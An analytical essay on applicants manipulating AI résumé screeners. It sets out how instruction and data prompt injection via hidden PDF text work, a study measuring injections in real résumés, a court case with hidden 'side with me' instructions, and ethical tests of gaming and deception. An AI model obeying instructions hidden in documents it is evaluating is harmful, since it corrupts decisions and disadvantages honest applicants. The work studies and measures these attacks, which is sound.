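# When Is It Legitimate to Manipulate an AI System That Is Deciding About You?

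## How AI systems screen applicants, and how applicants try to influence them

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or filters people for a decision, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Employers use AI evaluators to sort job applicants, and some landlords and lenders use them to assess tenants and borrowers. A decision subject is the person who stands to gain or lose from the decision. Most decision subjects try to make a good impression by wording things carefully and choosing what to leave out. Some also hide text in their documents that the software reads but a human reader does not see. Hiding text is a form of manipulation, which means covertly influencing an evaluation in a way that bypasses the qualities it should assess. Calling an act manipulation in this sense does not imply that it is wrong.

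### How many employers screen with AI

Employers use screening software largely because they receive so many applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, and Google received over 3 million applications that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). The same article reports that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automated system" to filter or rank applications, a statistic that journalists often repeat. Such a system need not be AI, since a simple rule that discards anyone without a required licence would count. The figure probably comes from Fuller, Raman and colleagues' *Hidden Workers*, a study by Harvard Business School and Accenture that predates ChatGPT. ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates* cites nearly the same figure from that study. The Star's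 *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), republished from the New York Times, changes the claim to roughly 90% of employers using AI to filter applications.

A more careful survey produced a much lower figure. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it in HR. Even the 27% overstates how many employers use AI to evaluate applicants, because it includes those that use AI only to write job advertisements or schedule interviews.

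Companies that sell résumé services report far higher AI use. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a Resume Genius poll in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, mainly for administrative and early-stage tasks. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (CPA Practice Advisor) summarises a MyPerfectResume survey in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects some applicants before any human review. Part of the gap may come from whom the pollsters asked, since a hiring manager might paste résumés into a chatbot without the HR department knowing. SHRM's figure of 27% is the better guide to formal adoption, but it measures the share of employers. Large employers adopt AI more often and attract more applications, so an applicant's chance of being evaluated by AI is probably higher.

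### From upload to shortlist

Suppose an accountant uploads her résumé as a PDF to an employer's applicant tracking system, the software that stores and sorts applications. The online form may first ask a few knockout questions, such as whether she holds a particular licence. A wrong answer ends her application, whatever her résumé contains.

If she passes, the software extracts the text from her file. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software then typically sorts that text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and often checks the fields against the job's requirements by keyword or rule. Older systems did little more than this and could screen out a candidate for using the wrong synonym. Newer ones add a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can assess a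 whole document against the employer's criteria and recognise that "closed the monthly books" is accounting experience. The output is a score, a ranking or a short written assessment.

A recruiter then opens the ranked list. According to Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, humans make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ, the hiring platform that supplied the résumés for Zhang and colleagues. But the ranking can still strongly influence who gets the job. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the accountant ranked 51st loses the job even though no person decided to reject her.

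The recruiter and the software may not have read the same résumé. A PDF is a set of drawing instructions, which specify the characters on a page along with their position and appearance. A person sees the finished drawing. A text extractor collects the characters and usually discards the appearance, so it can pick up text that nobody looking at the page would notice. This happens by accident too. Zhang and colleagues found watermark fragments from file-conversion tools and decorative text that blended into the design. The accident also has a reverse side for anyone who hides text on purpose, because the recruiter's own screen may show the extracted text instead of the original page. Tracking software most often makes all the text visible, the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds (2025), in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?*

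### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI system will read in order to change what the system does. It has two forms, which exploit different weaknesses.

Instruction injection tells the system what to conclude, for instance that this applicant deserves the top score. It can work because the employer's software puts the job to be done (compare this candidate with these criteria) and the text of the résumé into one prompt, which the language model receives as a continuous sequence of words. The model has learned in training to carry out requests that it finds in text, and no firm barrier separates the employer's words from the applicant's. Developers can make the model less likely to follow the applicant's instructions by marking off the parts and training it to treat the résumé only as material to assess, but it must still infer which words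 carry authority. A human clerk seldom has this difficulty, because the clerk already knows who the employer is. Neil Gong, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that when one part of a prompt comes from an untrusted source, an attacker can use that part to steer the whole.

Data injection adds hidden content, true or false, to raise an applicant's score, such as a list of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. This content includes no instructions, so the system isn't misled about whose instructions to follow. It looks for relevant qualifications, as the employer asked, and finds some where the recruiter cannot see them. The accountant might hide the name of a program she uses every day or a certificate she never earned, and the software cannot tell which is true.

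Data injection is also older, since hidden keywords could fool a simple keyword search long before employers had language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is still the more reliable of the two. A parser may drop a command that fits none of its fields before any model reads it, but it will put a hidden skill in the skills field.

### What the hireEZ study measured

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés for hidden text, after hireEZ had removed names and contact details. The first collection covered July 2024 to November 2025 and held 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The second went back to July 2019 and held 113,405 résumés from several employers' applicant tracking systems.

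Their main detector works in two stages. Simple rules first pick out text that a person could hardly see, and a language model then classifies each passage as an apparent attempt to influence screening or a harmless artefact. To check it, the team built a second, slower detector that compares an image of each page with the text a machine extracts from that page, and ran both on 62,029 résumés. They then inspected samples by hand and found real injections in all 100 sampled résumés that both detectors had flagged, and in 60 of 100 that only the main detector had flagged. From this the team estimated that 86.1% of the main detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% for the slower one. They used the main detector for the full count because it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

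It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rates in the two collections were close, at 1.19% and 0.91%.

Around 1% is a fair reading of the evidence, but Zhang and colleagues are a little too confident in calling it a conservative lower bound. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the true count among flagged résumés is nearer 1,750, or 0.9% of the total. Missed cases would raise the figure, and nobody knows how many there are. The team found no injections in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample of that size cannot rule out injections in up to about 3% of such résumés, three times the rate they measured.

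Data injection, most often of hidden skills, made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one. Only roughly 140 résumés, about one in 1,400 of those examined, contained instructions, so the commands that circulate on social media are a small part of the practice. The instructions were also crude; most combined several well-known tricks, and the team found none of the machine-optimised strings that security researchers have developed in the laboratory.

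The share of résumés containing prompt injections has recently fallen in both collections. In the older one, it stood between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer one, it fell from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues guess that publicity about prompt injection drove the rise and that fear of detection drove the fall, though they test neither idea. Kingery reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025, but in the number of injected résumés, which can grow while their share falls. If the number rose sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the total number of résumés passing through the product must have grown about tenfold.

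The rate did not vary much by type of applicant. In the newer collection it was 1.26% among applicants with master's degrees, 1.07% among those with bachelor's degrees and 0.56% among those with doctorates, though the doctorate figure is based on seven résumés. Entry-level and executive candidates were above average in both collections, and managers were lowest. The team links this pattern to competition for entry-level jobs and high stakes for executive ones. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, and its rate was near the average.

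These numbers don't show whether applicants intended the injections or whether the injections worked. The paper labels the flagged résumés "malicious", but Tianlong Chen, a co-author, told Kingery that the team ascribes no malice to the applicants, some of whom may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Max Leaming, who heads data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services may have added the text. The team had no hiring outcomes for the résumés and chose not to try injections on live systems because it feared harming real applicants.

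### Why surveys and counts disagree

Job seekers report using prompt injections far more often than the hireEZ study found. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey by a company that sells hiring software, 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had used them, and 52% of the others were considering it. But according to The Star, Greenhouse found prompt injections in only 1% of the résumés on its platform in the first half of 2025.

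The figures differ partly because the survey counts people who have ever used an injection, while the platform counts documents. But this can hardly explain the whole gap. If 41% of applicants inject and only 1% of résumés contain an injection, the average injector does it in about one application in forty, which is odd for someone who has already prepared the file. It seems likelier that many respondents understood the question loosely. Greenhouse describes prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", and someone who had packed a résumé with visible keywords, or written it with a chatbot to please the software, might well have said yes. A detector of hidden text would not register either practice. The 41% is better evidence of how many people feel entitled to outwit the filter than of how many hide text from a recruiter.

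In the same survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught a hidden prompt, which fits the low counts quite well. If 1% of résumés contained hidden prompts, a manager who had reviewed a hundred résumés would have a better than even chance of receiving at least one such résumé, but would not notice every one.

ManpowerGroup's numbers fall in between. The Star reports that the company detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, though Leaming told Dodds that the share among all its résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". The scanned résumés may not be typical. The company also counts hidden text in general, some of which may be innocent. At hireEZ, about half of the résumés flagged by the first-stage rules proved innocent at the second stage. ManpowerGroup, Greenhouse and hireEZ all have a commercial interest in the subject, but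 hireEZ's figures deserve the most weight because only they come with a published method and a check by hand.

The people involved disagree about whether injection helps. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been reasonable two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". A recent graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with an ordinary résumé, and six interviews and then a job from about 30 with hidden prompts. Her account has no control group, and Leaming's employer has an interest in discouraging the practice. Controlled experiments on rankings are better evidence than either account, and rankings also matter for what other applicants stand to lose.

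The same story quotes two people who disagree about whether hiding instructions in a résumé is acceptable. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, did it and received five interview invitations within days, along with at least one rejection from a recruiter who found the text. He reasoned that recruitment agencies screen with AI, and "if it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible, because she wants people "who are presenting themselves honestly". Razak's defense depends on how recruiters behave, whereas Park expects honesty from applicants regardless.

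## What counts as manipulation: self-improvement, self-presentation, gaming and injection

Razak and Park disagreed about hidden text, but applicants can try to get past a filter in many other ways, and nobody objects to some of them. Suppose Dana is applying to be a payroll manager at a hospital. The advertisement requires five years of payroll work and experience supervising staff, both of which she has, and lists the database language SQL as desirable. An AI evaluator will rank the applications, and a recruiter will read the ones near the top.

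Dana has seven options. She could learn SQL and add it to her résumé. She could reword her true experience in the job advertisement's terms, so that "sorted out pay queries with ward managers" becomes "stakeholder management". She could leave out the year she graduated, because it shows that she is 58 and some employers avoid older applicants. She could add hidden text that lists keywords for skills she really has, or that names a professional certificate she never earned. She could write a visible request that any AI system reading the résumé judge it fairly. Or she could add a hidden instruction to rate her highly.

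### Four questions about each act

Four questions help in assessing each option. Is the content true? Can a human reader see it? Does it inform the evaluator's judgement or bypass it? Does Dana merit the outcome?

An act informs the judgement if it gives the evaluator better evidence of how well Dana would run a payroll, which is what the employer cares about. It bypasses the judgement if it raises her score regardless of how well she would run one.

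Merit depends on which outcome is at stake. Dana meets the stated requirements, so she doesn't deserve to be rejected as unqualified. But if the recruiter will read only 50 applications and 50 stronger people have applied, she doesn't deserve to have hers read.

| What Dana does | Is it true? | Can a human see it? | Does it inform or bypass the judgement? | Does she merit the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
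| Learns SQL | Yes | Yes | Informs | Yes, if the skill makes her a strong enough candidate |
| Rewords true experience | Yes | Yes | Informs, unless the new words inflate it | Yes, if the old wording undersold her |
| Leaves out her graduation year | Nothing false, but incomplete | The gap is visible | Informs, by removing an irrelevant fact | Yes, if her age would have counted against her |
| Hides true keywords | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes, if the filter would have wrongly rejected her |
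| Hides a false certificate | No | No | Bypasses | Only if she deserved it without the certificate |
| Openly asks for a fair reading | Neither true nor false | Yes | Neither, if the reading was already fair | Yes, if a fair reading is all she gets |
| Hides an instruction to rate her highly | Neither true nor false | No | Bypasses | Perhaps a place on the shortlist, but not a top score given on command |

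The false certificate is the only outright falsehood in the table. The hidden instruction contains no claim about Dana, so anyone who thinks it worse than rewording must object to something other than a false statement. The last column is awkward because Dana is qualified, so she might deserve a place on the shortlist even if she lied to get it.

### The causal test

Of the seven acts, only learning SQL changes Dana herself. Some computer scientists use that difference to separate improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes the quality an evaluator wants to know about, *Y*, from the evaluator's prediction of it, *Ŷ*. A person who learns how the evaluator works may respond by changing her features, such as her qualifications or the words on her résumé. The response is improvement if it raises *Y*, and gaming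 if it changes *Ŷ* but not *Y*.

The running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, in which case an applicant who contributes more to get the job also becomes better at it. Or good engineers might be more likely to contribute, in which case the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving her skill. The company's records could show the same correlation either way.

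The same doubt applies to Dana's SQL course. If SQL helps payroll managers catch errors, learning it is improvement. If careful people are merely more likely to learn SQL, the course will raise her score without making her more careful, and her months of honest study count as gaming under the causal test. Intuition is a poor guide to which is true. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds as if it would.

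The formal version compares two expected values. For a screening rule *f* and an applicant who starts with features *x*, the improvement is

*I*(*f*; *x*) = E[*Y* after she responds to *f*, given that she started with *x*] − E[*Y*, given *x*].

Miller and colleagues define a rule as incentivising improvement if people's responses to it raise, on average, the quality it is meant to predict; otherwise it incentivises gaming. The result depends partly on how much effort each response takes. An exam score does not cause knowledge, but an exam can still make people study if studying is easier than cheating. Hidden text pushes a résumé filter towards gaming, because it lets people raise their score with almost no effort. Miller and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, anyone who could always find a rule that incentivises improvement could use that ability to work out which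 features cause which. Data on past applicants generally can't settle that without experiments, so an employer that knows only which résumés went with good performance may be unable to tell whether it is encouraging improvement.

The test is too blunt for moral purposes. It counts rewording, leaving out the graduation year, hiding a false certificate and hiding an instruction all as gaming, because each can raise Dana's score without making her better at payroll. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming in nearly the same way, as changing one's behaviour to affect an algorithm's estimate "without causing any change to the key characteristic" it measures. Neither definition depends on whether the first estimate was right, so better wording counts as gaming even if Dana undersold herself in her first draft and the change makes the estimate more accurate.

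### How people present themselves to an AI

The causal test is partly right about self-presentation, because visible and sincere-looking answers can shift a score without any change in the person. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI is assessing them.

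The most useful of the studies included a group who described how they approach tasks without any assessment being mentioned to them. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 among people who believed a human would assess them and 5.85 among people who expected an AI to. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have been equally analytical to begin with. People also adjusted their answers for a human assessor, but by less than half as much as for an AI.

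The participants came back at least four days later, and many now faced a different assessor. The researchers then imagined an employer that accepted only people who scored above 6, and calculated that 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. That figure needs some caution because the pass mark was hypothetical, and because few people give identical answers twice, so some would have crossed it by chance.

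In another study, which offered a real reward, Goergen and colleagues told 1,789 people that their ranking of eight personal attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, would determine whether they could join a research pool. Each person's ranks for the analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, and a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a human, which is a small shift. A trial with real job advertisements on the freelancing site Upwork found a shift in the same direction, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

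The cause seems to be people's beliefs about what AI values. When the researchers asked people to consider why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between algorithm and human disappeared. The difference shrank but remained when they told people that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, which is roughly Dana's situation.

None of these people hid anything, and the experiments did not test whether a real AI evaluator favors people who present themselves as analytical. But the experiments do show that truth alone is a weak safeguard. Dana could describe her experience accurately in every line and still come across as a different sort of manager. However, the recruiter would be reading the same words as the software and could ask her about them. People also tailor their applications to human assessors, so a rule against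 doing so would rule out most job applications.

### Gaming as winning what one does not deserve

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), mainly ask whether fear of gaming justifies keeping criteria secret. They start from Bambauer and Zarsky's definition but argue that strategic behaviour harms society only when it wins people decisions they do not deserve. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as strategic behaviour that brings "unwarranted positive outcomes", so avoiding an unjustified rejection does not count.

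Two kinds of strategic behaviour therefore do not count as gaming. One is improvement, as when a borrower starts paying her debts on time because she has learned that credit scores reward it. The other is what Cofone and Strandburg call strategic error correction. They imagine a parole system that ought to detain only people who are likely to commit violent crimes, but that predicts rearrest for any offence because data on rearrest are easier to get. A prisoner who poses no risk of violence lies about a drug addiction, so the system wrongly predicts that the police will not rearrest her and frees her, which is the right decision. Their examples from hiring and housing are easier to sympathise with. In these, applicants alter their names or other details to escape racial or gender bias that a system has learned from past decisions. Dana's missing graduation year belongs with these examples.

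On this view, whether Dana is gaming depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the filter would have rejected her only because she wrote "pay queries", then rewording corrects a mistake. So does hiding the right keywords, but so do the false certificate and the hidden instruction, provided that they get her no more than she deserved. Cofone and Strandburg accept this kind of result in the parole case but acknowledge that it is controversial.

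So "not gaming" cannot mean "permissible". A lie that leads to the right decision may still be wrong because it is a lie. In practice, Dana is also badly placed to judge whether her rejection would be a mistake, because she usually doesn't know how the filter would have ranked her and knows almost nothing about the other applicants. She also has an obvious interest in believing that it would be.

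An older definition gives almost the opposite result. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which Hardt also co-wrote, defines gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give someone an unintended advantage. By that definition, rewording a résumé to suit the software could well be gaming, but inventing a certificate could not, because it is dishonest. Cofone and Strandburg, however, treat a false education entry on a résumé as a standard gaming strategy. So if two people agreed that Dana had gamed the filter, one could mean that she reworded her résumé and the other that she lied on it.

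Hidden instructions do not fit easily into any of this work. Bambauer and Zarsky list four gaming strategies: avoiding the system, altering one's conduct, obfuscation (adding confusing data to interfere with surveillance) and reporting false information. An instruction to rate Dana highly is none of these. In 2019, Cofone and Strandburg assumed that applicants could not influence how a system combines the facts it receives, which was reasonable for the scoring formulas they had in mind. But an applicant who injects instructions into a language model is trying to influence that step.

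### Manipulation as hidden influence

Much of the unease about hidden text concerns how Dana gets a result, rather than whether she merits it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Persuasion appeals openly to that power, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation often uses deception, but they argue that it need not create a false belief.

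They were writing about companies influencing individuals, as Uber did when it tried to keep its drivers on the road. Dana is an individual influencing an institution. She affects the decision of the recruiter, who relies on a ranking without knowing what produced it. Rewording is then a form of persuasion, since the recruiter reads the same words as the software and can discount them. Hidden keywords are manipulation even if they are all true.

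The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes Susser and colleagues, who hold that influence is manipulative only if people are not aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. If Dana's text shows up on the recruiter's screen, as Peditto said it most often does, the recruiter can easily become aware of it. The same file could therefore manipulate an employer who can't easily see the text, but only embarrass Dana in front of one who can.

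The encyclopedia also raises an objection to the whole approach. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are familiar kinds of manipulation, yet their targets usually notice them. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, even if the influence is not. Others define manipulation by its effect on reasoning, so open influence can count if it works without giving the person reasons.

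The dispute affects whether Dana's open request counts as manipulation. Suppose a language model gives a slightly higher score to anyone who asks it to be fair. The request would then raise her score while revealing nothing about her payroll work, just as nagging can get results without offering reasons. It also counts as prompt injection, but it does not dictate a conclusion, and the recruiter can see it and ignore it. If manipulation has to be covert, the request is not manipulation, and that seems the better standard for job applications. An employer that dislikes such requests can tell applicants to leave them out and see whether they have.

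The encyclopedia separates what counts as manipulation from when manipulation is wrong, so Dana's hidden keywords can count as manipulation even if she has a good excuse.

### Who decides where the line is

All these definitions assume that a careful enough observer could sort the acts from outside. Malte Ziewitz studied how people sort them in practice, through fieldwork in Britain with search engine optimisation consultants, whose clients pay them to move websites up the search results. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his study of the "ethical work" this involves. Like Dana, the consultants depend on a ranking system that somebody else controls. Ziewitz found that the boundary between good and bad optimisation kept shifting, and that the search engine's operators created much of the ambiguity and left the consultants to cope with it.

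Hiring has a similar ambiguity. If an employer tells people to tailor their applications but doesn't say how far they may go, Dana has to guess. Copying the advertisement's vocabulary stops looking like a trick and becomes sensible once enough applicants do it. Hidden text still looks like a trick, at least to recruiters such as Park.

Ziewitz's finding explains why the line moves, but it can't show that the line is in the right place at any given time. The system's operator usually has the most say in where it goes, and has its own interests. Miller and colleagues concede that people usually use "gaming" to mean something bad from the operator's point of view. Van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, tries to reclaim the word. She argues that where the stakes are high, as in insurance, health and welfare, people should have a right to understand how these systems work and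 adjust their behaviour in response. She disagrees with Cofone and Strandburg less than the title suggests. She excludes malicious exploitation, and a driver who brakes more gently after learning how an insurer scores braking has probably become safer, which they would call improvement.

### Hidden but true keywords

The tests give the most conflicting results for Dana's hidden list of skills that she really has. This is also the most practical of the hard cases, because most of the injections in the hireEZ study were hidden content such as skills. Nobody knows how much of that content was true.

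Suppose the filter looks for the phrase "payroll reconciliation". Dana has done this work for six years, but her résumé says she "checked pay records against bank payments", and the software misses the connection. She hides the missing phrase in her file. Under the causal test, this is gaming because her ability has not changed. Under Cofone and Strandburg's definition, it is not gaming if rejecting her would have been a mistake. For Susser and colleagues, it is manipulation if the recruiter could not easily discover what she did. The consultants Ziewitz studied might want to know what other applicants do and what the employer tolerates.

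The best defence of Dana is that she is writing for both software that needs the exact phrase and a recruiter who prefers plain English. Web designers also write for two audiences when they attach descriptions to pictures for software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Most visitors never see these descriptions, and few people would call them manipulative. Dana's hidden phrase likewise gives the software a true and relevant fact it would otherwise miss.

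But if the phrase is true, Dana could put it where the recruiter can see it, and it would help her just as much with the software. Hiding it only prevents the recruiter from questioning it. This matters even though Dana is honest, because somebody who has never reconciled a payroll could hide the same phrase and gain the same points. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a signal is informative only when people who have the quality can send it more easily than people who lack it. A visible claim meets this condition to some extent, since a liar may have to defend it at an interview. A liar who hides the claim from the interviewer avoids that difficulty unless somebody detects it.

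Hiding true keywords is therefore still manipulation, because it bypasses the check that connects the claim to the skill. It is milder than the false certificate, since the software ends up with accurate information about what Dana can do. If the application form had a box for search terms that the recruiter could open, Dana could enter the same words there without manipulating anyone.

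## The fraud objection: is it deception if only a machine is addressed?

Natalie Park rejects people who hide text because she thinks they are presenting themselves dishonestly. Spelled out, her complaint is that hiding text in an application is a kind of fraud. The argument has four premises:

1. The hidden text leads the employer to rely on a score that does not reflect the applicant's record.
2. The applicant intends this, and intends to gain from it.
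3. Intentionally getting someone to rely on such a score is deception.
4. Deception for gain is wrong unless something special justifies it.

If all four are true, hiding the text is wrong unless the applicant has a special justification. The charge is moral, and the legal meaning of fraud is narrower in some ways and wider in others.

### The score and the intention

The first premise fits the false certificate and the hidden instruction. If Dana, the payroll manager, hides a certificate she never earned, the software scores a record she doesn't have. If she hides an instruction to rate her highly and the model follows it, the score reflects the instruction. But the premise doesn't fit her hidden true keywords, because a score that credits her with work she has done reflects her record better than the score she would otherwise have got. Someone who objects to the keywords has to object that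 they avoid the recruiter's scrutiny.

The premise also assumes that the trick works. If the software removes the instruction before any model reads it, the employer relies on an accurate score, and Dana has tried to deceive the employer without succeeding. Most of the objection to what she did still applies, because she tried to cheat.

As for the second premise, an applicant intends nothing if a template or résumé service added the text without her knowledge. Other applicants might hide text to find out whether anybody reads what they send. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, gave this explanation after he hid instructions in his court filings telling any AI system that read them to side with him. He said he was auditing the court's AI because some earlier orders contained only the word "denied". Judge Walter Spader did not find this credible (Berman 2026,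 *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). An honest audit is possible, but it doesn't need an instruction to side with the auditor.

### Lying, deceiving and instructing

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

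A hidden instruction fails the first condition because it is a command. Commands, questions and greetings don't state anything, so on this definition nobody can lie by using one. An applicant who orders a program to rate her highly hasn't told it anything about herself that could be true or false.

The hidden certificate is a false statement, but it may not be a lie, because it may not be addressed to a person. On the traditional definition, a person can lie only to something they believe is a person, which rules out goldfish and robots. They can still lie to other people through a machine, as a bank customer does by typing false answers to a cash machine's questions. Dana's upload looks similar, because she knows that the software handles applications on behalf of people, but she hopes no human will read the claim. If the software copies the certificate into a profile that the recruiter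 reads, Dana has lied to the recruiter. If the software only adjusts her score, nobody forms a belief about the certificate, and it is doubtful that she meant anyone to.

Deception is much broader than lying. Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, an untruth or an addressee. In Kant's example, a person packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The thief sees the bag and draws the wrong conclusion, though nobody has told him anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists commands among the things people can deceive with. So "I only gave an instruction" is a defence against the charge of lying but not the charge of deceiving.

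### Whom the applicant deceives

A defender of injection might argue that if a language model has no beliefs, it cannot have false ones, so there is nobody to deceive. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

But the recruiter has beliefs. She sees Dana in twelfth place and assumes the software put her there by comparing her résumé with the job's requirements. Dana knows this is false, and she prepared the file so that the recruiter would go on assuming it. Like the packed bag, the software is an object used to mislead a person.

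The concealment is good evidence that Dana intended this. Spader reasoned the same way about Elliott, who could have addressed any AI reader in plain, visible words; hiding the instruction was "itself, evidence of its malicious purpose." "Malicious" is too strong for most job applicants, but it is sound to infer that they intended to mislead. An instruction to the software is no use to a human reader, and an applicant who expected the recruiter to approve of it would have little reason to hide it. The inference is weaker for keywords, which an applicant might hide just to keep the page readable. A fair test is whether the applicant would mind if the recruiter saw them in the extracted text.

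Spader also compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, one made privately to the judge that the other side can neither hear nor answer. The comparison fits hiring poorly, because every application goes privately to the recruiter and applicants never see one another's résumés. But his simpler premise, that a reader of a document should be able to assume that what she sees is what the writer wrote, applies well to hiring.

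The account is harder to apply when software rejects and invites people on its own. Then nobody looks at Dana's ranking, so nobody forms a false belief about it. The manager who installed the filter does believe that it selects people on the merits of their résumés, and Dana has made that false in her case. She did not create that belief, but the most common objection to the traditional definition is that deception need not create a new false belief. If that is right, taking advantage of an existing one can be enough.

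A different reply is that everybody in the job market knowingly uses tricks and expects others to do the same. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that people lie only when they vouch for the truth of what they say, and that two cynical negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their limits are not vouching for anything. Fame Razak's remark that recruiters use AI too is partly a version of this reply. But both negotiators expect bluffing, whereas a hidden instruction depends on the employer not expecting it. An employer who did would remove the text or disregard the score.

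### If Dana is qualified

Suppose that Dana is one of the best applicants, and that the instruction puts her in twelfth place, where an accurate reading would also have put her. The recruiter correctly believes she is a strong candidate, so Dana may not have misled anyone about anything that matters.

In Sartre's story *The Wall*, which philosophers often use in discussing lies, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was. Dana hasn't deceived the recruiter about her ability either, but that too is luck. She didn't know how an accurate reading would have ranked her, and the instruction would have worked just as well for somebody who could not run a payroll.

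The recruiter is also still wrong about how Dana got onto the list. Whether that matters depends partly on whether she would have acted differently had she known, and Park certainly would have. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since it makes the deception matter only because recruiters dislike deception. For some jobs, though, the employer has a better reason to care. Srivastava (2026), in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, relays a Business Insider report about Paul Lee, chief executive of a captioning company, who found a hidden prompt in an application for a legal and compliance post. A compliance officer is supposed to stop people from getting round controls, and a payroll manager handles everyone's wages. An employer filling either job would reasonably want to know that an applicant had tampered with the first control she met, however competent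 she was.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Few people would dispute the fourth premise in its general form. One reason to accept it, from Carson's account of lying, is that a liar invites others to rely on her and then betrays their trust. Deception without a lie can betray the same trust.

Many people nevertheless think it is less bad to mislead someone than to lie to them. The philosopher Holger Baumann calls this view widespread in the abstract of a 2015 article listed on PhilArchive, and sets out to answer Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul, who think it rests on a mistake. If the view is right, the hidden instruction is somewhat less wrong than the false certificate. But a natural reason to judge misleading less harshly is that the victim draws her own conclusion from words she can examine, and could have asked another question. A recruiter who cannot see the text cannot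 examine it or know to ask about it, so this reason barely applies to hidden instructions.

The words "unless something special justifies it" leave room for a defence. An applicant might say that the evaluator is unjust, that its criteria are secret, or that she was asked something the evaluator had no right to ask. The law sometimes tolerates a lie in that last case. With any of these defences, she admits that she deceived someone and tries to excuse it. Wanting the job cannot be enough, because the other applicants want it too.

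### Do people cheat machines more readily?

Hiding text from a recruiter may not feel much like lying to her face, even to someone who accepts all of this. Experiments on cheating help explain why.

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked people to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. Each winning toss earned two Swiss francs, and since nobody could check, anyone could claim the full 20. Some participants reported by calling an experimenter on Skype without video, and others typed their results into an online form.

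Honest reports should average 50% winning tosses. Callers reported 53.8% and form users about 62%. The researchers estimated cheating rates by assuming that nobody cheated to lose money. Since half the tosses should have been losers, the callers' average implies that they reported 7.6% of their losing tosses as winners. The rate for form users was 23.4%, about three times as high.

Unlike the call, the form was written and no person received the report. Two further groups tested these differences separately. People who typed their results to an experimenter in a live chat reported 55.9% winners, close to the callers. People who spoke to an automated line with the experimenters' recorded voices reported 60.1%, close to the form users. Whether a person is present therefore seems to matter more than whether the report is spoken or written. The researchers attribute this to people not wanting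 to look dishonest to somebody. In support, they found that people were almost three times as likely to claim a suspicious eight, nine or ten wins to a machine as to a person, but about equally likely to claim six or seven.

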